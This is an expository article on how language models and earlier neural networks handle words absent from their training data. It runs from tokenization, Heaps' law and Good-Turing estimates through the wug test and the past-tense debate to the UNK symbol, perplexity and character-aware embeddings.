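# How language models treat words absent from their training data

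## What an unseen word is, and why models keep meeting them

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text, its training data, to predict how a text continues. No body of text contains every word of a language, because people keep coining words, misspelling them, borrowing them from other languages, inventing product names, and combining roots and endings in new ways. For example, Oxford University Press (2026) chose "slopaganda" as its word of the year in *Oxford Word of the Year 2026*. The word means low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and spread online. A model whose training data ended before the word appeared can interpret it only from its parts and the text around it.

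### Words, tokens and word parts

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a byte (the small unit of storage in which computers hold characters). The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The network transforms these lists in stages, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens, and then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training repeats this prediction across the training data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

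Tokens smaller than words are called subwords. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "probability" into "prob" and "ability". Such tokenizers use the statistics of letter sequences, so their pieces need not mean anything. Linguists divide words into morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning or grammatical function. "Cats" has two, "cat" and "-s". Inflection changes a word's grammatical form, as in "walk" and "walked". Derivation makes a new word by adding an affix (a prefix or an ending), as in "available" and "availability". The difference matters when guessing a new word's meaning. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) notes that inflection tends to change meaning predictably, while the exact meaning of a derived word is often hard to predict. A compound joins whole words, as in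 "snowline", and a blend fuses parts of words, as "slopaganda" fuses "slop" and "propaganda".

Linguists don't agree on what a word is. Chinese is written without spaces, and Jurafsky and Martin show that the Chinese sentence for "Yao Ming reaches the finals" therefore has three words under one standard and five under another. For English, researchers usually define a word as a string of characters between spaces or punctuation marks.

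### Four meanings of "unseen"

Papers on new words use "unseen", "novel" and "out-of-vocabulary" loosely, for four situations that call for different evidence.

An out-of-vocabulary word has no single entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, but it may still be common in the model's training data. For example, "probability" is out-of-vocabulary for a tokenizer that splits it in two, although any large English corpus contains the word many times.

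An unseen word, in the strict sense, is a string that never occurred in the training data. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-J, an open model, on invented adjectives such as "tegornable", with 50 for each of four endings. They confirmed that none of these adjectives appeared in the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-J. Invented test words like these are called nonce words.

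Rare words, unlike unseen ones, do appear in the training data. The Pile contains "manipulativity" 26 times, against 1,544 times for "manipulativeness". Twenty-six occurrences may be enough for a model to have stored something about the word, so a correct answer about it could come from memory or from generalizing from other words. These counts are occurrence frequencies. A pattern's type frequency is the number of different words that show it, such as the number of different nouns ending in "-ity".

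Finally, a familiar word can acquire a new meaning. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites the Chinese word for "fish farming" (养鱼), which people now also use for keeping several romantic prospects going at once. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) gives the English example "ice", used for petrol or diesel cars that occupy charging spots meant for electric ones.

A test of generalisation has to establish that the word being tested never occurred in training, because otherwise a correct answer could come from memory rather than a grasp of the pattern. The possible answers have to be absent from the training data too, so Hofmann and colleagues also confirmed that neither of the two nouns that could be formed from each adjective, such as "tegornability" and "tegornableness", appeared there.

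*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) compares tests of whether models can combine familiar parts in new ways. Models with pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on general text) scored far lower when the test used words absent from their pretraining text. Models without pretraining showed no such drop, so the new words had not simply made the test harder. Prior exposure to the original words had probably inflated the pretrained models' earlier scores.

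Many studies don't establish that their test words were absent from all of a model's training data. In one task from *Evaluating Subword Tokenization* (2024), a model has to decide whether a word contains inflection, derivation or compounding, and every test word includes at least one subword missing from the task's 5,400 training examples. This limits what the model could learn from the task, but the same words may well have appeared in its pretraining data.

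Counting how often a string appears in the training data does not show whether a new sense of it appeared there, and a model's success or failure on the word is also hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues found that translation systems did worse on new words than on ordinary vocabulary, even when the new words had emerged before 2020. Because many of these new words reuse existing ones, Zheng and colleagues concluded that missing word forms do not fully explain the errors.

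### Why new words do not run out

One might expect a large enough corpus to exhaust the language. Counts show otherwise. Jurafsky and Martin list about 31,000 different words in Shakespeare's 884,000 running words, 38,000 in the million words of the Brown corpus of American English, and 13 million in a Google collection of a trillion words, even though that last figure leaves out every word with fewer than 40 occurrences. The relation is known as Heaps' law, or Herdan's law:

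V = k × N^β

V is the number of different words, N is the number of running words, and k and β are constants that depend on the corpus. Reported values of β often lie between 0.44 and 0.56, but are sometimes higher. With β at 0.5, a corpus four times as long contains twice as many different words, so the vocabulary keeps growing with the corpus, but at a slowing rate.

The slope of the curve, βV/N, is the rate at which new words appear as more text is added. For the Brown corpus, with β at 0.5, the rate is 0.5 × 38,000 / 1,000,000, or 1.9%. If the same curve held up to a trillion words, the rate would fall by a factor of a thousand, to roughly one new word in 50,000. So long an extrapolation is only a rough guide, but at that rate a service handling a billion words a day would still receive about 20,000 unseen words daily.

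New names and technical terms keep appearing, while grammatical words such as "of" hardly increase in number. Some patterns also produce one new word after another. *Dictionary.com’s 2026 Word of the Year Is…* (2026) names "maxxing" as the winner and lists "looksmaxxing", "tokenmaxxing" and "nonnamaxxing" (adopting the habits of an Italian grandmother) among the words formed from it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) notes that in languages that pack more grammar into each word, new text contains relatively many forms missing from the training vocabulary, and that a change of subject area is another major source of missing words.

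A second route to the same conclusion starts from the words that occur exactly once. If N1 is the number of such words in a corpus of N running words, then the chance that the next word is one the corpus lacks is about

N1 / N

The Good-Turing estimate is the probability that the next word of a text will be one that hasn't appeared in the corpus. It equals the number of words that occur exactly once in the corpus, divided by the corpus's total word count. Alan Turing developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If 20,000 words occur exactly once in a corpus of 1,000,000 words, the estimate is 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2%, or about one new word in every fifty.

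A word with probability p has a p(1−p)^N chance of being missing from N independent draws and then turning up on the next one. Its expected contribution to N1 is the chance of drawing it exactly once, Np(1−p)^(N−1), so its expected contribution to the estimate N1/N is p(1−p)^(N−1). The two expressions differ by a single factor of (1−p), which is almost 1 for a rare word. In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire show that, summed over all words, the expected values of the estimate and of the true chance differ by at most 1/N. They also bound the error for any one sample. In the example above, that bound puts the true chance below about 2.9% with 95% confidence.

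All of this assumes that words occur independently of one another. But in real text, a word that appears once in an article tends to appear again, and the next article may be about something else. The 2% is best read as an estimate for more text of the same kind.

### How researchers test models on such words

The simplest method is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to competing forms. Hofmann and colleagues placed the two candidate nouns for each invented adjective after 12 prompts and took the noun with the higher probability as the model's preference. The method needs no instructions and works on models that cannot hold a conversation, but it only ranks the forms provided, and the model may give even the higher-ranked form a tiny probability.

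Asking the model to produce a form is more demanding. The wug test of 1958 did this with children, who supplied the plural of an invented noun. Invented roots need care, because an odd-looking root may not have one correct answer. In Turkish, a root's last vowel and last consonant determine the shape of its endings. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes keeping those two letters of a real root and replacing the others at random, in proportion to how common each letter is in the language, so that the new root takes the same endings.

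Models can be tested on a new word's meaning by having them define it or match it to a sentence or scenario, and the format can change the result a great deal. A single score for "understanding new words" would average over these differences. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese coinages and existing words with new senses. Kimi-K2.5, the strongest model, gave acceptable definitions for 67% of the existing words with new senses, but when choosing which of four sentences used the new sense, it was right 98% of the time (chance is 25%). Some models could also explain a playful respelling correctly but gave a paraphrase instead of the ordinary spelling.

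Besides checking a model's answers, researchers can examine its internal representations. They run a word through the network and record the lists of numbers it produces at each stage. They then check whether the numbers for an unfamiliar word come to resemble those for a known one, or whether a simple classifier can tell singular from plural using the numbers alone. Information found this way is present in the network, but the model may not use it.

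### Scoring a word that spans several tokens

Choosing by probability requires a score for words that the tokenizer has cut up. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Because such products become very small, researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(word) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

A probability is at most 1, so each further token adds a log-probability that is zero or negative. Suppose one form has two tokens with probabilities 0.02 and 0.5, and another has three with probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms sum to −4.6 and −5.3, so the shorter form scores higher only because the other has an extra token to predict.

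In an ideal model, splitting a word would not distort its probability, because the product of the pieces' probabilities would be the same however the word was split. Actual models assign some probability to other ways of splitting the same string, and a calculation based only on the standard split leaves that share out. The probability of a word split into many pieces also depends on token sequences that were rare in the model's training data. Zheng and colleagues found that, among new words, those not built from existing ones had the most fragmented splits and the highest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. That pattern alone cannot separate the effect of a word's newness from the effect of splitting it.

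Dividing the sum by the number of tokens is a common remedy, but it can overcorrect. In the invented example, the averages are −2.3 and −1.8, so the longer form now scores higher. When two candidates have different numbers of tokens, a result that holds under both the sum and the average is more reliable than one that holds under only one of them.

Pimentel and Meister identified a separate error in many studies. GPT-family tokenizers indicate where a word begins but not where it ends. After "mark", the next token might be "er", so the product of the token probabilities for "mark" includes the probability of "marker". To correct this, the product is multiplied by the probability that a new word or the end of the text follows "mark", then divided by the probability that a new word starts where "mark" begins. In the two lines of research they re-examined, the correction changed the measurements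 significantly but not the conclusions. It could matter more for inflection. If the tokens of "wugs" are those of "wug" plus one more, the uncorrected score of "wug" is always at least as high as that of "wugs", even in a sentence that requires the plural.

### Checking that a word is absent

When a training corpus is public, anyone can check whether a word is absent from it. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index for counting any exact sequence in a corpus of a trillion tokens. The index is built on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, applied it to the training corpora of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, at about thirty milliseconds a query.

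A count of zero doesn't prove that a word is absent from the training data. An index returns nothing when it is down or the query is malformed, so Nik Khah began every batch with a phrase certain to be present, "It is a truth universally acknowledged". The index matches tokens, and *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that a leading space or a capital letter changes the tokens, and so the count. A search for an invented word should therefore include its capitalised form and its form at the start of a line. The index may also cover only part of the training data. OLMo-2 models, for example, finish pretraining on a separate mix of text that the public index omits. Guessing that a text is absent is less reliable than searching for it. Nik Khah changed a word in each of twelve famous lines to make sentences that the corpus should lack, but two of them were variants that people had really written.

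The developers of closed models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. They can try to infer exposure from the model's behaviour, on the theory that text a model has seen is easier for it to predict. Nik Khah tested this on sentences with exact counts, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A small OLMo-2 model scored 0.60 on ordinary sentences from novels, and sentences with hundreds of copies were no easier to detect than those with a handful. Only famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, reached 0.83, and the test included just twelve of them. All these sentences had at least ten words, and a single invented word offers even less to measure.

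For closed models, the remaining option is to coin words at random after the model's release and keep them unpublished until the test is over. "Wug" no longer qualifies because it has been in print since 1958. Even a newly coined word may turn out to be someone's surname or username, so testers can only conclude that it is probably absent from these models' training data.

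## Invented verbs and the first neural networks, from 1958

### The wug test

A child who says "gutches" cannot have memorised the plural, as they might have with "witches", because nobody uses the word "gutch". Jean Berko built an experiment on this reasoning in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). Berko checked a list of the 1,000 words most frequent among first-graders to see which English endings they already knew. The experiment used 27 coloured picture cards and invented words that obey the sound patterns of English. One card showed a birdlike animal and then two of them. The experimenter called the first a wug, said there was now another one, and left the child to finish the sentence "There are two ___." Other cards showed a man who knew how to "rick" or "spow", and the child had to say what he did yesterday.

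Nineteen preschoolers aged four and five took the whole test, as did 61 first-graders aged five and a half to seven. Another 14 preschoolers answered half of the inflection questions in a trial run. Twelve adults, all college graduates, gave the answers that Berko counted as correct.

The children did well on the most common endings. 91% said "wugs", and 78% gave an acceptable past tense for "bing", nearly always "binged". They did much worse when the ending needed an extra syllable. Although 91% could say "glasses", only 36% said "tasses" for more than one "tass", and 28% said "nizzes". Similarly, 73% said "melted" but only 33% said "motted". Most wrong answers repeated the word unchanged. The children therefore knew the words "glasses" and "melted" but often could not extend their pattern to new words.

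Berko concluded that children of this age work with definite rules, simpler than those of adults. Their plural rule might be just "add a z sound". English does not allow a z directly after a k, so the z in "biks" would turn into an s without any further rule. Words such as "lun" and "kra" support this reading, because adding either s or z to them would make a pronounceable English word, and no child chose s.

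Three-quarters of the adults gave "glang" or "glung" as the past of "gling", and half gave "bang" or "bung" for "bing". The children almost never used such irregular forms, and only one of 86 said "bang". Nearly all English verbs in "-ing" have irregular pasts, like "sang" and "clung", and the adults extended that pattern to verbs they had never heard. The wug test showed that people generalise beyond the words they have memorised, but not how they do so, since they could form "wugs" either by applying a stored rule or by analogy with similar words they know.

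### A network with no stored rules

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland argued that behaviour can follow a rule even though the mechanism producing it contains none. They compared such behaviour to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another. Their test case was a well-known sequence in children's speech. Young children first say "came" and "went", later say "comed" and "goed", and eventually return to the correct forms. Many researchers took the errors as proof that the child had discovered a rule.

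The network received the sounds of a verb and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. Its input was a fixed set of units, each either on or off, so a word of any length had to become a pattern over the same units. Rumelhart and McClelland did this in four steps:

1. They cut the word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Cat" becomes #ka, kat and at#, where # marks the edge of the word.
2. They broke each sound down into features, such as "vowel", "nasal" or "made at the front of the mouth". With 35 sounds there are over 42,000 possible triples, and linking every input triple to every output triple would have taken about two billion connections.
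3. They let each unit stand for a triple of features. One unit, for example, comes on whenever a vowel stands between two consonants that block the airflow through the mouth, as in "came". They kept 460 such units.
4. They blurred the pattern by also switching on most of the units that differed from a correct one in a single neighbouring sound. What the network learned from one verb would then carry over to similar verbs.

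Each of the 460 input units had a connection to each of 460 output units, which makes 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. To compute output unit i, the network adds up the weights from the active inputs:

net_i = Σ_j a_j × w_ij

Here a_j is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off, and w_ij is the weight between the two units. The output unit then comes on with probability

p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i) / T))

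where θ_i is the unit's threshold and T, set at 200, controls how random the outcome is. A unit whose input exactly equals its threshold comes on half the time, and one whose input exceeds it by 600 comes on about 95% of the time.

The program learned by comparing each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the program added 1 to each weight from an active input and lowered the unit's threshold by 1. If a unit was on when it should have been off, the program did the reverse. The procedure did not mark verbs as regular or irregular.

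Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for 190 more rounds. Performance on the early irregular verbs promptly fell. For about twenty rounds, forms such as "gived" were stronger in the output than forms such as "gave", before the correct forms recovered.

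A toy version with eight input units shows why. Seventeen of its 18 patterns followed a regularity and one broke it. All the patterns shared the same weights, so 17 of every 18 adjustments pushed those weights towards the regularity. The network had begun to learn the exception before training on the full set, but lost it within ten rounds of that training. Once the network made few errors on the regular patterns, the exception had more influence on the weights, and after 500 rounds the network got it right nearly every time.

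The dip in the full simulation was largely due to the training schedule, which jumped from ten verbs to 420. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that this jump exaggerates what happens to a child, but they pointed out that young children's vocabularies do grow very rapidly at some point.

### What the network did with new verbs

The final test used 86 verbs that were absent from the network's training data, 72 of them regular and 14 irregular. The network set over 90% of the output features correctly, but a 10% error rate would still mean 46 wrong features out of 460, enough to spoil a word. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore also ran a slower procedure that assembled whole words from the active features and gave each candidate a strength between 0 and 1. They counted any candidate with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response. The results for the 72 regular verbs were as follows.

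| Candidates at or above 0.2 | Regular verbs |
|---|---|
| The correct past tense only | 48 |
| The correct past tense and at least one wrong form | 12 |
| Wrong forms only | 6 |
| None | 6 |

For the 14 irregular verbs, the network produced the correct past tenses "bid", "wept" and "clung", but it also produced "weeped" and "clinged". For most of the others, it gave regular forms such as "catched" and "digged".

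Rumelhart and McClelland reported that their model produced the correct form for 60 of the 66 regular verbs that drew any response. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) counted 24 failures among all 72 regular verbs, or 33%, in the same results. The two counts are compatible because Pinker and Prince included the six verbs with no response and treated a verb as a failure if any wrong form reached the threshold, even when the correct form did too.

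They were more concerned with the kinds of errors than with the number. The network produced both "mailed" and "membled" for "mail", and both "toured" and "toureder" for "tour". Its candidates for "squat" included "squawked", and those for "sip" included "sept". For "type" it produced only "typted", with the ending added twice. It gave no response for some verbs, including ordinary ones such as "jump" and "pump".

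Rumelhart and McClelland had defended these results in advance. They wrote that children are not perfect at the task either, and that the children in Berko's study gave regular pasts to invented verbs only about half the time. They expected that people would occasionally double an ending, and that extra connections among the output units would filter out the strangest forms. The comparison with Berko's children supports them on how often the network made errors, but less on the kinds of errors it made. Children who failed on "mot" and "bod" mostly left the verb unchanged. The network also left some verbs unchanged, such as "guard" and "kid", but it produced "membled" too, which resembles nothing Berko reported.

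### Rules for some verbs, memory for others

Pinker and Prince traced the errors to the network's design, which had no way to represent "the stem, whatever it is". A rule that adds -d to a stem works for any verb, but the network could only apply what it had learned about particular sound features. If a new verb combined those features in an unfamiliar way, the network might produce no output stronger than background noise.

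They also criticized the use of triples. "Slit" and "silt" have no sound triples in common, so the coding doesn't capture how alike they are. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight", but both words consist of the same set of triples, so no network that reads only the set could tell them apart. The design also made some impossible languages easy to learn. No known language inflects words by reversing them, but the network could learn to form a past tense that way, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy a word, because it would only need to link each triple to its mirror image.

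Another objection was that separate networks for the past tense and for plurals would each have to learn from scratch the same general fact about which consonants English allows side by side. Pinker and Prince used this fact to explain why "walked" ends in a t sound and "jogged" in a d sound, why adjectives such as "hooked" and "winged" differ in the same way, and why some plurals end in an s sound and others in a z sound.

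In place of a single network, they proposed what became known as the dual-mechanism view, in which speakers memorise irregular past tenses and produce regular ones by rule. So "went" comes from memory, and a verb with no stored past tense gets the regular ending, whatever it sounds like. Memory also explains why the ten most frequent English verbs are all irregular, and why irregular verbs tend to become regular as people use them less. Families of similar words, such as "blow", "grow" and "throw", help speakers remember the rarer irregular forms. But a verb can sound like the members of a family without belonging to it, since "glow" and "flow" are regular.

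Pinker and Prince accepted that the "-ing" pattern still extends to new verbs, as in the "glang" and "glung" of Berko's adults, and attributed this to resemblance among memorised words. Their strict division between rules and memory required that regular inflection not depend on resemblance, and later experiments supported this. People were more willing to inflect an invented verb irregularly if it resembled existing irregular verbs, as "spling" does, but they added the regular ending to the odd-sounding "ploamph" as reliably as to "plip". The 1986 network's regular endings, by contrast, varied strongly with similarity to the verbs it had learned.

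Connectionists, the supporters of such networks, replied that a "rule" only approximately describes how people talk, and that no rule operates inside the speaker. In their view, language processing is graded, and the same connections handle "walked" and "went". They also questioned how separate regular and irregular verbs are. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that "felt" and "caught" end in a t sound, as many regular pasts do, and that most irregular verbs keep most of the stem. Because of this, their network learned verbs like "feel" more easily than verbs like "see". A theory in which speakers memorize "felt" as they memorize "went" needs another explanation for why "felt" resembles regular pasts.

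A better network could not settle the argument just by getting more verbs right. Pinker and Prince accepted that a network might be the hardware that runs the rules, as circuits run a program. To reject rules, someone would have to show that nothing inside a successful network corresponds to one.

### Modern networks trained only to inflect

In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the English past tense with an encoder-decoder network. The encoder reads the symbols of a word in order and turns them into lists of numbers. The decoder then writes the output one symbol at a time, using those numbers and what it has already written. This network doesn't need triples, can distinguish "albal" from "albalbal", and always outputs a string instead of a loose set of features. *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen, 2021) reports that Kirov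 and Cotterell argued their network avoids the drawbacks Pinker and Prince had found in the original.

A network can overcome the 1988 objections to the old design and still be a poor model of how speakers treat new verbs. An invented verb has no correct past tense, only forms that people prefer to different degrees, so researchers measure how well a network's scores for those forms correlate with people's preferences. Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater made this comparison in 2019, in *Are We There Yet?* *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) cites their work as evidence that encoder-decoder networks correlate poorly with human answers on wug tests.

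English is an awkward language in which to settle the point, because its regular past tense is also by far its commonest. A network that had learned only to favour the majority pattern would look much like one that had learned a rule. German plurals separate the two possibilities better. Heitmeier and colleagues give these shares of German nouns, by type frequency:

| Plural ending | Example | Share of nouns |
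|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | Tasse, Tassen (cups) | 56.5% |
| -e | Tag, Tage (days) | 23.9% |
| no ending | Daumen, Daumen (thumbs) | 13.3% |
| -s | Kamera, Kameras (cameras) | 2.6% |
| -er | Brett, Bretter (boards) | 2.3% |

Grammatical gender accounts for much of the size of even the largest class, which includes 97% of feminine nouns. Some linguists argue that the rare -s is the regular plural, the one speakers use when no other pattern fits. They cite a 1988 experiment in which speakers used -s on invented nouns slightly more often than its frequency would predict. Other linguists reply that the other patterns already explain everything a default rule for -s would explain. If the first group is right, a learner that relies only on frequency should make mistakes with German plurals.

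Kate McCurdy, Sharon Goldwater and Adam Lopez tested an encoder-decoder network on these plurals in 2020. The network received the spelling and gender of a singular noun and had to write the plural. Heitmeier and colleagues report that it was right on close to 90% of real nouns held out of training. German speakers varied a great deal in the plurals they chose for invented nouns, and the network varied much less. Its high score and its poor match with speakers may both come from training on real nouns, which rewards a network for settling on one right answer, while an invented German noun often has several plausible plurals.

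### When the test words are not really new

In 2022 Omer Goldman, David Guriel and Reut Tsarfaty identified an error in how researchers had been measuring such networks. Since 2016 a series of public competitions had compared inflection systems across many languages, and the reported accuracies were high. But the tests often held out some forms of a verb or noun while leaving other forms of the same word in the training set. Linguists call the dictionary form that represents all of a word's forms its lemma, so the problem is known as lemma overlap.

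A network trained on "pongo" ("I put"), from the Spanish verb "poner", might be tested on "ponga", a form used after expressions of wishing or doubt. "Ponga" is not in the training data, but the unusual stem "pong-" is, so the network needs only to attach a common ending. A score on such items therefore reflects both knowledge of the pattern and memory of the particular verb.

The remedy is to hold out every form of a test word, not just the exact string being tested. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply under this stricter test, a result they credit to Goldman and colleagues and to a 2023 study by Jordan Kodner and colleagues. Rumelhart and McClelland's test avoids the error because none of their 86 verbs had appeared in training in any form. Invented words avoid it too, because no other form of the word exists.

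### A Spanish verb pattern, February 2026

"Poner" also follows the pattern that Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues studied in February 2026. Its stem is "pong-" in "pongo" ("I put") and in all six present subjunctive forms, such as "ponga" and "pongas" (the subjunctive is used for wishes and doubts). The other five present-tense forms have "pon-", as in "pones". Neither sound nor meaning explains why "pongo" shares a stem with the subjunctive, so a learner has to pick up the grouping from the forms themselves. About 7% of Spanish verbs follow this pattern.

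The researchers trained five small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to inflect Spanish verbs sound by sound. Each network received two forms of a verb and had to produce a third. The training set had 232 verbs and the test set had 66 others. A transformer has no built-in way to represent the order of its input, so its designers attach a position to each symbol. In two of the networks, the researchers also gave sequential positions to the grammatical labels, such as "first person singular". In the other three, they gave every label the same fixed position because they considered the order of labels meaningless.

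On real verbs that choice made a large difference. When 10% of the training verbs followed the "poner" pattern, close to the natural share, the fixed-position networks got 68–70% of all test forms right, against 53% and 59% for the other two. On verbs with that pattern, they got 55–58% right, against 10% and 37%. When such verbs made up 90% of the training set, all five networks scored almost the same overall, but their accuracy on regular verbs fell to 24–29%. The networks did badly on whichever kind of verb was rare in training, even when it was the regular kind.

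The study compared the networks with people using answers from 107 native Spanish speakers in an experiment by Andrew Nevins, Cilene Rodrigues and Kevin Tang, published in 2015. The speakers saw two forms of each of 15 invented verbs and supplied a third. Each verb's stem alternated between two versions, such as "bus-" and "but-". The table gives the share of answers that used the stem that the "poner" pattern predicts, for networks trained on the 10% mix.

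| | "I" form, as in "pongo" | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Fixed-position networks | 0–4% | 79–88% |
| Sequential-position networks | 47–50% | 47–50% |

All five networks followed the pattern more often than the speakers did on average, but none followed it the way speakers did. The fixed-position networks had correctly grouped "pongo" with the subjunctive on real verbs, but on invented verbs they used the special stem throughout the subjunctive and almost never in the "I" form, where speakers used it most. The other two networks showed no preference between the forms. Training on more verbs of the "poner" type did not help, and the fixed-position networks' overall score on invented verbs fell from 43–44% to 32–37%.

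Linguists disagree about whether such patterns are real in speakers' minds. Nevins and colleagues took the speakers' low figures as evidence that this one is not, while a 2024 study of Italian found that speakers are sensitive to a similar pattern. The invented verbs make the networks' results harder to interpret, because Spanish has no verbs that alternate between "bus-" and "but-". The networks therefore had to handle an unfamiliar consonant change as well as an unfamiliar verb, and the experiment cannot show which of the two caused their errors.

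## The unknown-word symbol and vectors built from spelling, to 2018

Language models have to read and continue running text, whereas inflection networks change the form of one word at a time. Until the mid-2010s, most language models treated each word as an indivisible unit. Such a model has a list of words it can read and write, plus an entry called UNK (short for "unknown") that stands for every other word. Researchers call this a closed vocabulary. A model with an open vocabulary can assign a probability to any string of characters, including a word nobody has written before.

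### What UNK hides

Before training a closed-vocabulary model, researchers chose a list of words and replaced every other word in the text with the symbol UNK. Such a model cannot tell "wug" from "gutch", because it receives UNK for both. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) report in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* that some researchers kept the 10,000 most common words, while others kept every word that occurred at least twice. The lists were short because a network that predicts the next word must compute a score for every word on its list. The usual version of the Penn Treebank, a standard English test collection, had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and no capitals or punctuation. According to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), 4.8% of the words in its text were UNK.

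*Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how replacing rare words with a single symbol damages a translation. The network had to translate an English sentence beginning "The ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis" into French. Its list of 200,000 English words lacked "ecotax" and "Pont-de-Buis", so it received "The UNK portico in UNK", with the same embedding for the tax and the town. Its French list was shorter, and its translation began "Le UNK de UNK à UNK", where a human translator had written "Le portique écotaxe de Pont-de-Buis". Later in the sentence, the translator used "démonté" (dismantled), which was also missing from the French list, and the network wrote "pris" (taken).

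Luong and colleagues used a dictionary to replace the UNK symbols in translations. They marked each unknown French word in the training data with the position of the English word it translated, so that the network learned to produce these positions along with UNK. A separate program then replaced each UNK with the dictionary's translation of the English word, or with the English word itself if the dictionary had no entry. With a vocabulary of 40,000 French words, this raised the translations' BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, by 2.3 to 2.8 points. The method needs a source text that contains the missing word's English counterpart, so it can't help a model that is writing freely.

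UNK does more harm in languages with many word forms. An English noun has two forms, singular and plural, while Cotterell and colleagues count at least 12 for a Turkish noun. A word list of a given length therefore covers fewer Turkish nouns, and a common noun may still have rare forms missing from the list. In *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs* (2017), Pinter, Guthrie and Eisenstein took ready-made embeddings for the 100,000 most frequent words in each of 23 languages and looked up the words of separate test texts. Words without an embedding made up 4.5% of the English text, 14.5% of the Turkish and 35.3% of the Basque. Part of the gap arose because the embeddings and the test texts sometimes divided words differently.

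### Why UNK distorts perplexity

Researchers usually score a language model by its perplexity on a test text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(w_i))

Here N is the number of words in the text and p(w_i) is the probability the model gave the i-th word, based on the words before it. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

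UNK makes a model's perplexity look better than it should. Suppose the next word of a test text is "portico". Model A doesn't have the word on its list and gives UNK a probability of 0.05. Model B has the word and gives it a probability of 0.001. Model A is scored on a probability fifty times as high, although it predicted only that some unlisted word would come next. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which a model with no words on its list would treat every word as UNK and reach an almost perfect perplexity.

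One correction divides the probability of UNK equally among the words it replaces. *CoTK* (2020), a toolkit for evaluating text generation, writes the corrected log-probability of an unlisted word as

log(p(UNK) / |R|)

where |R| is the number of different words that UNK stands for. If UNK stands for 600 words in the example, model A's credit falls to 0.05 / 600, or about 0.00008, and model B is now ahead by a factor of 12. The correction treats all unlisted words as equally likely, and it requires a complete list of them. Two models' scores are comparable only if their listed and unlisted words add up to the same total set.

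A simpler remedy is for everyone to use the same vocabulary as well as the same test text. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, but their vocabularies contain 33,278 and 267,735 words respectively, so perplexities on the two are hardly comparable. The problem remained after models stopped using UNK, because models that split words into pieces also differ in their vocabularies. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, therefore provides a standard vocabulary and recommends bits per byte for models that don't use it. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's total probability, divided by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every model.

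### Vectors from letters

A word's spelling often gives clues to its grammar and meaning, and replacing the word with UNK discards them. *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (Kim, Jernite and colleagues, 2015) replaced the usual table of word embeddings with a network that computes a word's vector from its characters. Each character has its own short vector. Small sets of weights called filters slide along the word, and each produces a high value where the letters match a pattern it has learned. The larger of the paper's two models had 1,100 filters, each spanning one to seven characters. The network keeps only the highest value from each filter, so a word of any length yields the same number of values. A further layer combines these values into the word's vector. A recurrent network, which reads the sentence in order and carries forward a running summary, uses that vector to predict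 the next word.

This model reached a perplexity of 78.9 on the Penn Treebank, against 85.4 for a similarly sized model with ordinary word embeddings. The gains were larger in more inflected languages, with perplexity falling from 493 to 371 in Czech and from 357 to 261 in Russian. These scores show better handling of listed words, not new ones, because UNK had already replaced unlisted words in the training and test texts. Kim and colleagues left it there to keep the comparison with earlier work fair.

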